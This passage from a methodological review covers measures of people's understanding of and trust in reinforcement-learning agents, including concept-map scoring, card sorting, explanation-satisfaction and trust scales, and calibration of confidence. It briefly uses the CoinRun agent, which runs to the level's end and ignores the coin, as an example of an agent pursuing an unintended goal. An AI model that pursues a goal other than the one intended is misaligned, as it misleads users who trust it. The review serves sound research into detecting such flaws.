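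### Turning the diagram into a score

This example is made up, but its facts about the tank are real. A researcher draws a reference map with four propositions, one of which is that damage to enemies adds to the expected reward. Anderson and colleagues report, for instance, that at the first decision the tank earned 21 points for damaging its target and 100 for destroying it. A participant then draws three links.

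| Proposition | In the reference | Drawn by the participant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemies adds to expected reward | Yes | Yes | Correct link |
| Expected reward decides the target | Yes | Yes | Correct link |
| Harm to friends subtracts from expected reward | Yes | No | Missing link |
| Later rewards add to expected reward | Yes | No | Missing link |
| Danger to a friendly city decides the target | No | Yes | False link |

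The last link is the mistake that many real participants made when they expected the tank to defend a city from enemy tanks.

*Measures for explainable AI* suggests breaking both maps down into concepts, relations and propositions, then calculating the percentage of each in the reference that also appears in the participant's map. The reference here has five concepts (damage to enemies, harm to friends, later rewards, expected reward and target), three kinds of relation (adds to, subtracts from and decides) and four propositions. The participant's map has three of the concepts (60%), two of the kinds of relation (67%) and two of the propositions (50%).

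The percentage for propositions is the most informative. Someone who copied the whole reference but reversed every arrow would score 100% for concepts and relations, and 0% for propositions.

All three percentages are flawed because they don't penalize errors. If the participant erased the false link about the city, none of the figures would change. *Measures for explainable AI* presents the overlap only as a sign of how complete a mental model is, and a researcher who treats it as a measure of accuracy will overrate people who draw a lot.

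Ruiz Primo uses two scores that together avoid this:

convergence = correct reference links drawn / all links in the reference

salience = valid links drawn / all links drawn

Convergence measures completeness, and salience measures how much of what the person drew is right. Suppose two more participants draw maps of the tank. B finds the same two correct links as the first participant, A, but adds six false ones. C finds all four correct links but adds eight false ones.

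| Participant | Correct links | False links | Convergence | Salience | Shared links / all links in either map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 50% | 25% | 0.20 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |

Convergence does not distinguish A from B, and it puts C far ahead of both. Salience puts A first, but it is just as easy to exploit, because a person who draws only one link scores 100% if that link is correct. The last column uses Sanneman and Shah's rule for reward functions, which counts omissions and errors equally. It also puts A ahead of C. The right order depends on the person's task. Someone who falsely believes that the tank protects cities may fail to step in when a city is in danger, while someone with no belief about cities might check.

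Older scoring schemes are mostly lenient about errors. Novak and Gowin's scheme, summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Rubric for Assessing Concept Maps*, gives 1 point for each valid proposition, branch or example, 5 for each level of hierarchy and 10 for each valid cross-link between different parts of the map. It deducts nothing for errors. Because levels and cross-links earn more points than propositions, the total depends heavily on the map's shape.

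The scoring method also affects reliability. In *Concept map assessment of classroom learning*, McClure, Sonak and Suen had pairs of graduate students score maps by six methods. The people who drew the maps had received 90 minutes of training. Reliability ranged from 0.23, which is too low to be useful, to 0.76. It was highest when the scorers judged each proposition separately, which is also the best method for comparing a map with what an agent actually does.

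### Whose map is the reference?

Experts draw different maps of the same subject, so Ruiz Primo collects maps from subject experts, teachers and researchers, and builds the reference from the links on which they agree. For an RL agent, researchers could similarly ask several people who know its training and have studied its behaviour. These people could still agree on a wrong map, because they may all describe the agent they meant to build instead of the one that training produced. A map based on the CoinRun agent's reward function would have this fault.

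A link can be correct even if it is missing from the reference. For example, a participant might write that the tank's own health affects its expected reward, which is plausible but not among the four propositions above. The researcher can test this link by changing the tank's health on a map and checking whether the agent's estimates change. This takes more work than counting matches, but without it, salience depends on which links the researcher thought of.

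The reference also determines how much a user is supposed to know. In the closest example from driving, *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019) compared what experts and ordinary users think an autonomous car consists of. The experts divided the system into perception, deliberation and action, and named components such as sensors, localisation and route planning. Sixteen people in a driving simulator mentioned many of the same components when describing such a car, but no component came up in more than 63% of their descriptions. Some overrated the car, for example by saying that it "is able to foresee dangers".

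Wiegand and colleagues built their standard, a "target mental model", from components that both experts and users had mentioned, rather than from the experts' full account. They left out some components that users considered less important, such as the map and the fusion of sensor data. Someone who had never heard of localisation could therefore meet this target while falling short of the experts' account. One expert said that trajectory planning was too complex for normal users, yet some participants brought it up themselves.

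This comparison covered components, like the percentage for concepts in the tank example. Two people may both mention sensors and route planning but disagree about how one leads to the other. A diagram with labelled links would have shown that disagreement.

### What a diagram can and cannot show

Unlike a prediction, a map of a person's beliefs shows how those beliefs fit together, including ones that rarely affect what the person predicts. The false link about cities would lead to a wrong prediction only on game maps with an enemy tank, which appeared at 3 of the 14 decisions in the tank study. If the researchers had chosen only game maps without an enemy tank, predictions would not have revealed the belief. A belief map can also show why someone is wrong. Two people may both expect the tank to attack a large fort, one because the fort is worth more points and the other because it threatens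 a friend.

A map rarely contains enough detail to produce a prediction. A participant may correctly draw that large forts bring more points and that they do more damage to the tank, but these links don't show which effect matters more to the agent. Researchers could ask people to put a weight on each link, but this would make the task harder. At least one older study found that people with better maps did not make better predictions.

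Time is harder to draw. An attack changes the tank's health, which changes its expected future rewards, which affect its next attack. A strict hierarchy cannot contain this loop, so instructions that ask for a hierarchical map, or a rubric that gives 5 points per level, are a poor fit for an RL agent. Ruiz-Primo, Shavelson and Schultz say there is generally no need to impose a hierarchy on a subject that lacks one. But when they tried instructions with and without a required hierarchy on two chemistry topics, they found no significant evidence that the effect of the instructions depended on the topic.

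One proposal is to use "chain maps" for sequences of steps. For an agent, each node could be a situation and each arrow an action. A participant could then draw the agent picking up the blue key, turning right and opening the blue lock. This chain covers one episode. To represent the whole policy, the participant would have to add a branch for every situation that changes what the agent does, and the drawing would soon become unmanageable. If the agent were still learning, the participant would also need to draw a new map at each stage.

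### Sorting cards and rating pairs

In card sorting, participants receive cards with one concept on each and group those they think belong together, so they don't have to draw anything. In an open sort they make up the groups themselves, and in a closed sort the researcher supplies them. The usual result is a *similarity matrix*, a table showing the share of participants who put each pair of cards in the same group.

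To score one person, a researcher could check whether each pair of cards is grouped together in both that person's sort and an expert's. The Jaccard index suits this better than raw agreement, as it does for rare codes in written answers. If an expert sorts ten cards into five groups of two, a participant who leaves every card ungrouped agrees with the expert on 40 of the 45 pairs but finds none of the five that the expert grouped together.

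Sorting a large set of cards tires people, who may then settle for groups that are just good enough. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?*, tested the common remedy of giving each person a random selection. They had 160 people sort items from shopping or banking websites, either all 50 cards or a random 30. The similarity matrices were comparable, although the themes of the groups could differ. Kuric and colleagues recommend 25 to 35 participants for the smaller sets, compared with the 10 to 15 that an earlier study recommended for full ones. Someone who gets 30 of 50 cards has a 36% chance of seeing both cards in a given pair, so 25 to 35 people provide about 9 to 12 judgements on each pair, close to the number from 10 to 15 people sorting the full set.

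In the same study, personality and cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer, were also related to how people sorted the cards. Differences between two groups may therefore partly reflect differences in their members' traits.

With *relatedness ratings*, participants rate numerically how closely each pair of concepts is related, instead of sorting the concepts into groups. A program can turn the ratings into a network. One such technique, Pathfinder, keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect route connects them more closely. The ratings distinguish strong from weak connections, but the number of pairs to rate grows quickly, from 45 for 10 concepts to 190 for 20.

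Neither method shows what a person means by a connection. Someone who groups "friendly fort" with "large penalty" may think that the tank avoids friendly forts, or that it attacks them and is penalized for it.

Sorting situations instead of words might work better. Participants could group together maps where they think the tank chooses its target for the same reason. Someone who believes it always attacks the biggest enemy would put a map with a large, healthy fort in the same group as one with a large, damaged fort, while someone who thinks health matters would separate them. The researcher could then check the groups against the agent's Q-values.

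### Correcting someone else's explanation

People can often recognise an idea that they would struggle to draw. In the *nearest neighbour* task, they choose the explanation or diagram closest to what they believe. The task is most useful if each wrong option contains one known misconception, so that choosing it identifies the person's mistake. For the tank, one diagram might show it attacking the largest enemy, another the weakest, and a third the enemy with the highest expected reward. The task has the same drawbacks as any multiple-choice question.

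In the *glitch detector* task, participants look for errors that the researcher has planted in an explanation. This tests whether they hold a belief firmly enough to object when they read the opposite. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people may miss errors because of "knowledge shields", arguments they use to protect an oversimplified view. For example, a participant who reads that the tank defends cities, but remembers that it failed to, might decide that the tank was too busy.

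Counting the errors found has the same flaw as counting overlap. If an explanation contains ten statements, three of them false, a participant who marks all ten as wrong finds every error. One remedy is to subtract the share of true statements marked wrong from the share of false ones marked wrong. That participant then scores 1 − 1 = 0, while someone who finds two of the errors and marks one true statement wrong scores 2/3 − 1/7, or about 0.52.

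In *ShadowBox Lite*, participants read a question and a proposed answer, list what is good and bad about the answer, and then compare their list with an expert's. *Measures for explainable AI* gives an example in which the question is how a car's cruise control works. The proposed answer describes a magnet on the drive shaft from which the control unit calculates the car's speed. The answer is only three sentences long, but it breaks down into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions.

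The sample responses still need considerable interpretation. One comment is that the explanation seems overly technical, which is a judgement about the writing rather than a belief about cruise control. Another is "I do not think the cruise control detects the engine speed." The explanation never claims that it does. It mentions detecting the rotation of the drive shaft and adjusting the engine speed, so the respondent may have confused the two. A researcher who only counted matches with the expert's list would miss this possible confusion.

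ShadowBox Lite is quick because nobody has to describe a whole system, but this also limits it to the topics in the proposed answer. If the answer leaves out future rewards, a participant may not mention them either. Reading the expert's list also teaches participants about the system, so researchers should collect any predictions before showing it.

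## Satisfaction and trust questionnaires

In satisfaction and trust questionnaires, participants rate how far they agree with a set of statements, and the researcher averages the ratings. These ratings have no wrong answers, whereas a researcher can identify a mistake when participants predict the wrong move or draw a false link. The questionnaires take a few minutes and need no ground truth, so they suit almost any study. Hoffman and colleagues published two of these scales, one for rating an explanation and one for rating the AI system.

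### Rating the explanation

*Measures for explainable AI* prints the current form of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has seven statements. Participants rate each statement from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), with 3 as neutral. The table paraphrases the statements for an RL agent and adds ratings from two invented participants.

| Statement | What the person judges | Participant A | Participant B |
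|---|---|---|---|
| From the explanation, I know how the agent works | Their own understanding | 5 | 2 |
| The explanation is satisfying | Their overall feeling | 4 | 3 |
| It has enough detail | The amount of information | 5 | 2 |
| It seems complete | Whether anything is missing | 5 | 2 |
| It tells me how to use the agent | Practical guidance | 2 | 5 |
| It is useful to my goals | Usefulness | 2 | 5 |
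| It shows me how accurate the agent is | What it reveals about the agent's competence | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | | **3.43** | **3.43** |

Two participants can give an explanation the same average rating even if one feels well informed but cannot use the explanation, and the other finds it useful without feeling that they understand the agent. Researchers should therefore report scores for individual items as well as the average. Some items are also hard to rate. People cannot judge whether an explanation is complete unless they know what it leaves out, and an item about how to use the agent does not apply to people who only watch it.

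Studies also use different versions of the scale. The 2018 original had an eighth statement, about being able to judge when to trust the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) keeps it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) changes it to one about how trustworthy the system is. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses the seven statements with a seven-point format and credits them to a different framework. A rating of 4 is favourable on a five-point scale but neutral on a seven-point one, so readers cannot compare the averages directly. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), "satisfaction with agent" means something different because it includes how much people enjoyed the agent.

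Hoffman and colleagues distinguish satisfaction with an explanation from *explanation goodness*. Users rate their satisfaction after working with the system. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness beforehand, using a yes-or-no checklist. An explanation can pass the checklist and still not satisfy users.

The checklist and the scale have nearly the same wording, and neither has an item on whether the explanation is true. In Huber and colleagues' study, about half of the redrawn Pac-Man images did not make the agent act as intended, and a judge could have ticked every item on the checklist without discovering this.

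### Rating the agent

The trust scale has eight statements in the same five-point format. In this table, two invented participants rate the CoinRun agent, which runs to the right end of the level even when the coin is elsewhere. One has worked this out, and the other believes the agent is looking for the coin.

| Statement | What the person judges | Knows it ignores the coin | Thinks it seeks the coin |
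|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident in it and feel it works well | Competence | 1 | 5 |
| Its outputs are very predictable | Predictability | 5 | 4 |
| It is very reliable and always correct | Reliability | 1 | 4 |
| I feel safe relying on it for right answers | Safety of relying on it | 1 | 4 |
| It works very quickly | Speed | 5 | 4 |
| I am wary of it | Distrust | 5, scored as 1 | 2, scored as 4 |
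| It can do the task better than a human novice | Relative skill | 1 | 4 |
| I like using it for decisions | Preference | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | | **2.1** | **4.1** |

Agreeing that one is wary indicates low trust, so the researcher reverses that item by subtracting the rating from 6. Reversed items help to catch people who agree with everything, but a single one doesn't help much, because someone who agrees strongly with all eight statements still averages 4.5. The same person would average 5 on the satisfaction scale, which has no reversed items.

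Hoffman and colleagues intended the trust scale for people with considerable experience of a system, and advised against using it right after an explanation. Participants in RL studies often see only a few clips or about a dozen decisions, so they have little basis for judging whether an agent is always correct.

### Whether the items belong together

Researchers usually begin to validate a scale by checking its internal consistency with *Cronbach's alpha*:

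α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_total²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the ratings on item i, and σ_total² is the variance of people's total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals vary more and alpha approaches 1. When all items vary equally, the formula reduces to

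α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between two items.

Adding items to a questionnaire raises alpha even if the items are no more closely correlated. With an average correlation of 0.43, four items give an alpha of 0.75, eight give 0.86 and sixteen give 0.92. Repeating a question in different words is also an easy way to get a high alpha. Hoffman and colleagues noted that the first four items of an older trust scale seem to be versions of the same question.

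A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one thing. Suppose four items concern felt understanding and four concern usefulness. If the items correlate at 0.7 within each set and 0.2 between the sets, alpha is still 0.85.

Alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures understanding. People might base all their ratings on how fluent an explanation sounds, and their answers would then be highly consistent whether or not they knew which fort the tank would attack. Alpha is calculated only from the ratings, so it could be just as high if every participant were wrong about the agent.

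Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the satisfaction scale, without saying whose ratings they used. They also report an average inter-item correlation of 0.71, but eight items with that average correlation would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95. One of the figures is probably wrong or mislabelled.

Their other evidence is thin. At a meeting of explainable AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each draft item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues counted both "essential" and "useful" as support, and their figures imply average support of 72% to 80%, depending on the respondents' background. The team dropped the only reversed item, which was about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing. This exercise shows what AI researchers think satisfaction consists of, but not how users would respond to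 the items.

Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that was not significant at the usual level (p < .08). Eight five-point items can add up to only 40, so either the test used another version of the scale or the figure is wrong. The bad explanations scored better than neutral even though they contained incorrect statements.

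Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a scale measures. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify a structure in advance, such as one factor behind all the items, and check how well it reproduces the observed correlations. Hoffman and colleagues do not report such an analysis for the satisfaction scale. Scales on related topics suggest that it might have more than one factor. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) covers only the inputs to a model, yet its items split into two factors, which are whether people understand an input and whether they see why it matters for the prediction. The factors correlated at 0.53 for numerical inputs and 0.66 for categorical ones. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) separates learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement from the start.

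Researchers also check whether a scale predicts an outside criterion, meaning a measure other than the ratings themselves. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023), for example, compares questionnaire answers with quantitative metrics. The right criterion depends on what the scale is claimed to measure. Systems that work should score higher on a trust scale, while a scale used as a sign of understanding should agree with a test such as predicting the agent's actions.

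### Testing the trust scale

Hoffman and colleagues asserted that their trust scale was reliable because its items resembled those of older scales with good results, but they did not test it. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues properly tested both this scale and the most widely used older one, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000).

In the study, 1,485 people in the United States each watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants completed both trust scales after each video.

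Hoffman and colleagues' scale did well at distinguishing good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 3.55 for the good chatbot and 1.73 for the bad one, and 3.14 for the good vehicle and 1.65 for the bad one. The difference between working and failing systems explained half of the variation in scores. A single factor fitted the ratings acceptably, and alpha was 0.95. Alpha was this high partly because the analysis combined good and bad systems, and people lower their ratings on most items when an AI fails. Judging by the published spread of scores, alpha for a single video would be about 0.90, which is still high.

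This is good evidence that the scale distinguishes working systems from broken ones. But the failures were so obvious that almost any question about the AI's quality would have distinguished them too. An RL agent that plays well but occasionally misjudges a close decision would be a harder test.

The older scale has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and its makers treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. This single-factor model fitted poorly. Separating trust from distrust improved the fit, but it was still inadequate in three of the four videos. An earlier study by Perrig and colleagues had found the same split, but only with a property valuation system that never failed.

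The split could partly reflect wording, since all the distrust items are negative statements. But wording alone does not easily explain why positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (0.40) than with distrust (−0.14), while negative emotions correlated more strongly with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues do not consider the question settled.

Hoffman and colleagues' scale has only one item on wariness, so it doesn't fully measure distrust if distrust is more than a lack of trust. A person with no opinion of an agent can get the same average score as someone who both trusts and distrusts it, perhaps for different tasks.

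Scharowski and colleagues also warn that a reliable trust scale may measure a related concept, such as how trustworthy the system seems, instead of trust. They recommend keeping the exact wording of tested scales.

### A questionnaire compared with performance

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a questionnaire for untrained users, with scores that would relate to how well people and AI work together. They wrote 30 statements, many adapted from earlier scales, about whether people could understand an explanation, use it and reproduce the agent's reasoning. Participants rated each statement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers reversed the ratings for negative items and then added up all the ratings.

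In the study, 286 people answered common-sense questions, such as which part of the body a runner had injured. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each of the 14 main questions and was wrong on five. Participants saw either no explanation or one of seven kinds, all written by the researchers. The agent was not an RL agent and had no real decision process to understand.

Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent, 0.43 with how socially competent it seemed, and 0.15 with the number of correct answers. All three correlations were significant, but the last is weak. About 55% of the people in the top half for questionnaire scores would also be in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Accuracy also measured how well people performed with the agent's help, so they could do well through common sense without understanding the agent.

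Counterfactual explanations received the highest ratings, with an average of 177 out of 210, and tables of probabilities received the lowest, with 145. But accuracy, trust and willingness to accept the agent's advice did not differ significantly between the types of explanation.

People who saw no explanations gave an average of 158, or 5.3 per item, although many statements were about explanations they had never received. They may have been thinking of the agent's suggestions. A favourable score on this questionnaire therefore does not by itself show that an explanation helped.

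Silva and colleagues also used factor analysis to cut the questionnaire to 14 items in three groups, with alphas between 0.81 and 0.83. They interpret the groups as transparency, usability and simulatability, which is how well a person could reproduce the agent's reasoning. All five items in the first group are negative statements and the other nine are positive, so the first group may reflect how people respond to negative wording. They derived the short version from the same 286 people's responses and left its validation to later work.

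The simulatability items are the most useful for studying mental models because researchers can check the answers. If a participant agrees that they could repeat the agent's steps or apply its reasoning to a new problem, the researcher can ask them to do it.

### When low trust is the right answer

The participant who understood the CoinRun agent rated their trust in it at 2.1, and the one who misunderstood it rated theirs at 4.1. A researcher who treated trust as a sign of understanding would rank the two participants' understanding in the wrong order.

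Trust is an attitude towards a system. Scharowski and colleagues use a common definition, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could be harmed. A moderately reliable system deserves less trust than a highly reliable one (Doebler, 2024), and trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system deserves. An explanation that reveals a serious flaw should therefore improve people's mental models and lower their trust.

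High trust can also be justified without much understanding. Someone who has seen an agent win a hundred similar games has good reason to expect another win, even if they cannot say how it chooses its moves. They are more likely to misjudge the agent when conditions change, because they do not know what its success depends on.

A study that shows people only one agent cannot tell whether higher trust is an improvement. Researchers need at least one good agent and one poor one, as in these invented results:

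| | Trust in the good agent | Trust in the poor agent | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.35 | 0.3 |
| Reassuring explanation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.85 | 0.3 |
| Revealing explanation | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.85 | 1.5 |

The reassuring explanation produces the highest average trust and the revealing one the lowest, but only the revealing one improves people's ability to tell the agents apart.

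Even this comparison treats each agent as good or poor overall. The CoinRun agent deserves trust only on levels where the coin is at the end. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that people often trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others, and recommends measuring trust repeatedly during a study. Asking about each type of situation separately would show whether people know where the agent fails.

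Ratings of understanding can also reflect approval. After each question in Silva and colleagues' study, participants rated whether they understood the reasoning behind the agent's suggestion and whether they agreed with it. The two ratings correlated at 0.79. People can understand why an agent is about to make a mistake, but these participants seldom reported understanding without agreement. A questionnaire about a flawed agent should therefore make clear that respondents can understand why the agent does something without thinking it is right.

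### What ratings are good for

A questionnaire is the natural tool for questions about explanations that concern people's attitudes, such as how much they trust an agent. People may follow an agent's advice because they have no time to check it, so their behavior does not show how much they trust it.

Attitudes also affect whether people use a system. According to *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, how transparent a technology feels to its users affects their trust, satisfaction and use. Developers of early medical diagnosis programs added explanations after finding that doctors would not accept the programs' conclusions on faith. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests that adoption may be the most powerful test of a system, but notes that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations. A developer who wants people to adopt an agent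 therefore needs to know what satisfies them, even if it teaches them little about the agent.

Ratings can also reveal drawbacks that an accuracy test misses, such as the unpopularity of the combined explanation in Amitai and colleagues' study or the mental demand of the reward bars in the tank study. Neither of Hoffman and colleagues' scales has an item on effort, so researchers who want to measure it have to add a workload question. People who find an explanation tiring may stop reading it outside a paid study.

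## How far self-reported understanding departs from accuracy

Whether people's ratings of their own understanding can replace a test depends on the purpose. A developer choosing between two explanations needs to know whether the better-rated one makes people more accurate. Someone deciding who may supervise an agent needs to know whether people who rate their understanding higher are more accurate than others who saw the same explanation. A user about to act on a prediction needs to know whether the predictions they feel sure of are more often right.

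Comparing group averages can give a different answer from comparing individuals, because an explanation can raise both average ratings and average accuracy even if the people who rate it highest are no more accurate than the rest.

### Rating four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues collected evidence on all three points from the same 100 people. They trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill or blue ghost it ate. The third earned half a point for every time step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for every time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing.

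There were four types of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

Each participant answered four questions with each type of explanation, 16 in all, and rated their confidence after every answer. After each set of four, they also rated their overall confidence, how easy the goal was to identify, and how well the explanation helped them understand it. The ratings in this table are averages out of 5. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

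| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video ranked first for accuracy and on all three ratings, so a developer who picked the best-rated explanation would have chosen correctly. The ratings were poor predictors of accuracy for the other explanations. The reward forecast ranked second for accuracy but last on all three ratings, below a saliency map that left people no better than guessing. The next-action sentence was rated almost as high as the video for understanding, but its accuracy was little more than half the video's.

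The low ratings of the reward forecast may have been fair, though. Participants using it identified the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time but the other three agents only about 30% of the time, probably because only the life-losing agent's rewards had a minus sign. Someone who relied on that sign would have been right to report understanding very little. Four explanations are also too few to show how closely ratings and accuracy agree in general, because moving one in the ranking changes the whole order.

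### Whether confident answers are right

*Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. The clearest way to measure it is to ask people for the probability that each answer is right. *Overconfidence* is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. In this invented example, three participants each give ten answers they call 40% likely to be right and ten they call 80% likely.

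| Participant | Right when 40% sure | Right when 80% sure | Overconfidence | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30 points | 30 points |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 20 points |

A is perfectly calibrated. B is badly overconfident, but B's surer answers are still much better than the others, so B's confidence is useful to anyone who knows to discount it. C is not overconfident on average, yet C's confidence carries no information at all. The last column detects C's problem because it ignores the direction of each error:

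average miss = Σ (n_k / N) × |p_k − c_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers given with probability p_k, c_k is the share of those answers that were right, and N is the total number of answers.

Towers and colleagues used a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". The levels don't correspond to exact probabilities, but the results show how often answers at each level were right. This table combines the top two levels as "confident" and the bottom two as "unconfident".

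| Explanation | Share of answers that were confident | Right when unconfident | Right when neutral | Right when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 68% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 35% | 33% | 37% |
| Next action | 55% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 18% | 25% | 24% |

With the saliency map, participants were confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only 45 of those 188 (24%) were right. This is overconfidence even without exact probabilities, because being "confident" implies a better than one-in-four chance of being right. Participants did little better with the next-action sentence.

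The map may have made people confident by suggesting a wrong answer. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, participants most often identified the life-losing agent as the dot-eater. Participants who thought the highlighted objects revealed the goal would have had a reason for their choice, even if a bad one, whereas people who were only guessing might have noticed that they had no reason.

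With the video, confident answers were right 57% of the time and unconfident ones 38%, an exception to the general finding that confidence did little to predict accuracy. The difference would have a p-value of about .03 if all the answers were independent, but they were not quite independent because each person gave four. The number of unconfident answers was also small, at 37.

Towers and colleagues also describe an opposite pattern for the next-action sentence, with accuracy falling as confidence rose. This pattern depends on the two ends of the confidence scale, which had 9 and 48 answers. Accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 29.7% across the three middle levels, which cover 343 of the 400 answers.

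Confidence was hardly related to accuracy within the three explanation types other than video. Across all 1,600 answers, confident answers were right 38% of the time, neutral ones 33% and unconfident ones 29%, but much of this difference arises because the video produced both more correct answers and more confidence than the other types.

### What a four-question test can miss

Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on self-reports to judge whether people can use an explanation. The overconfidence supports their conclusion, since it appears in hundreds of answers. They also report that people's ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy, but this evidence is much weaker. They give no coefficients, and each person's accuracy with an explanation is measured with four questions, so luck strongly influences it.

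With the video, 9 people got none of the four questions right, 24 got one, 23 got two, 33 got three and 11 got all four. A standard formula, known as Kuder-Richardson 21, estimates the reliability of such a test from the number of questions k, the average score M and the variance of the scores s²:

reliability = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − M(k − M) / (k s²))

With k = 4, M = 2.13 and s² = 1.35, the result is about 0.35, so roughly a third of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people and the rest is due to chance.

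Unreliable measures weaken any correlation between them. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test)

Suppose that felt understanding and real ability correlate at 0.4, and that a single rating has a reliability of 0.6 (both figures are assumptions). If the measure of ability has a reliability of 0.35, the expected observed correlation is 0.4 × √(0.6 × 0.35), or 0.18. In a study of 100 people, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss this relation slightly more than half the time.

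Towers and colleagues suggest asking ten or twelve questions per explanation in a future version, with fewer explanations for each participant. Twelve questions like the existing ones would have a reliability of about 0.62, which would raise the expected correlation to 0.24. A study of 100 people would detect a correlation of that size about two times in three.

For the other three explanations, the scores varied about as much as they would if everyone had the same chance of being right, so there were almost no differences in ability for the ratings to correlate with. Because hardly anyone had understood, the lack of a correlation is little evidence either way about whether people can judge their own understanding. The high average ratings are still a problem, because people who could barely identify the goals gave the next-action sentence an average of 3.50 out of 5 for understanding.

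The correction estimates how two underlying qualities are related, but it does not improve the ratings, so a manager who has one rating from each person will still misjudge many of them. It also magnifies sampling error. In a study of 100 people with the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.10 becomes a corrected 0.22, with a margin of error of about ±0.43.

Unreliable tests can also make people look overconfident. The nine people who got no video questions right were partly unlucky, and with a reliability of 0.35 they would be expected to get about 1.4 right on another four questions. If they had rated themselves slightly below average, they would look more overconfident than they were. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this effect, regression to the mean, accounts for some of non-experts' well-known tendency to overestimate their abilities, and that researchers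 still debate how much.

Inattention may have added more noise. The survey included comprehension questions but no check that participants kept reading. Those who spent longer on the 16 questions tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.325), as would be expected if some people rushed. Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, but in a sample of 100 it is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ .001). Random clicking on both the questions and the ratings would usually hide a real relation between accuracy and the ratings.

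Other studies can check how much inattention matters by repeating the analysis on only the attentive participants. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) did this with 128 people who rated visualisations of AI decisions with and without explanations written by a language model. The estimated gain in perceived understanding was 0.35 for all participants and 0.38 for the 75 whose attention the researchers verified. Inattention therefore made little difference to this result, but a gain in perceived understanding is not evidence that people understood more.

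Towers and colleagues add that Huber's and Septon's studies support the same conclusion. Those results mainly concern average ratings of different explanations, so they provide little evidence on whether, among people who saw the same explanation, those who feel better informed are more accurate.

### A longer test

A 20-question test gives a better chance of finding a relation between people's ratings and their accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people such a test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. The study used a simulated classifier instead of an RL agent, and its task was designed so that common sense wouldn't help. Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether the AI would label it Class A or Class B. The label depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, but random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find.

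A heat map on the line indicated where to look. Baer and colleagues varied its correctness by shifting it to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the important stretch, and each participant saw only one level. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, then rated the explanations on five items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

In this table, the reliabilities come from applying the same formula to the published averages and spreads. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

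| Correctness of the heat map | Accuracy | Reliability of the test | Correlation of ratings with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 0.85 | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.67 | Near 0 for most items |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.29 | Near 0 for most items |
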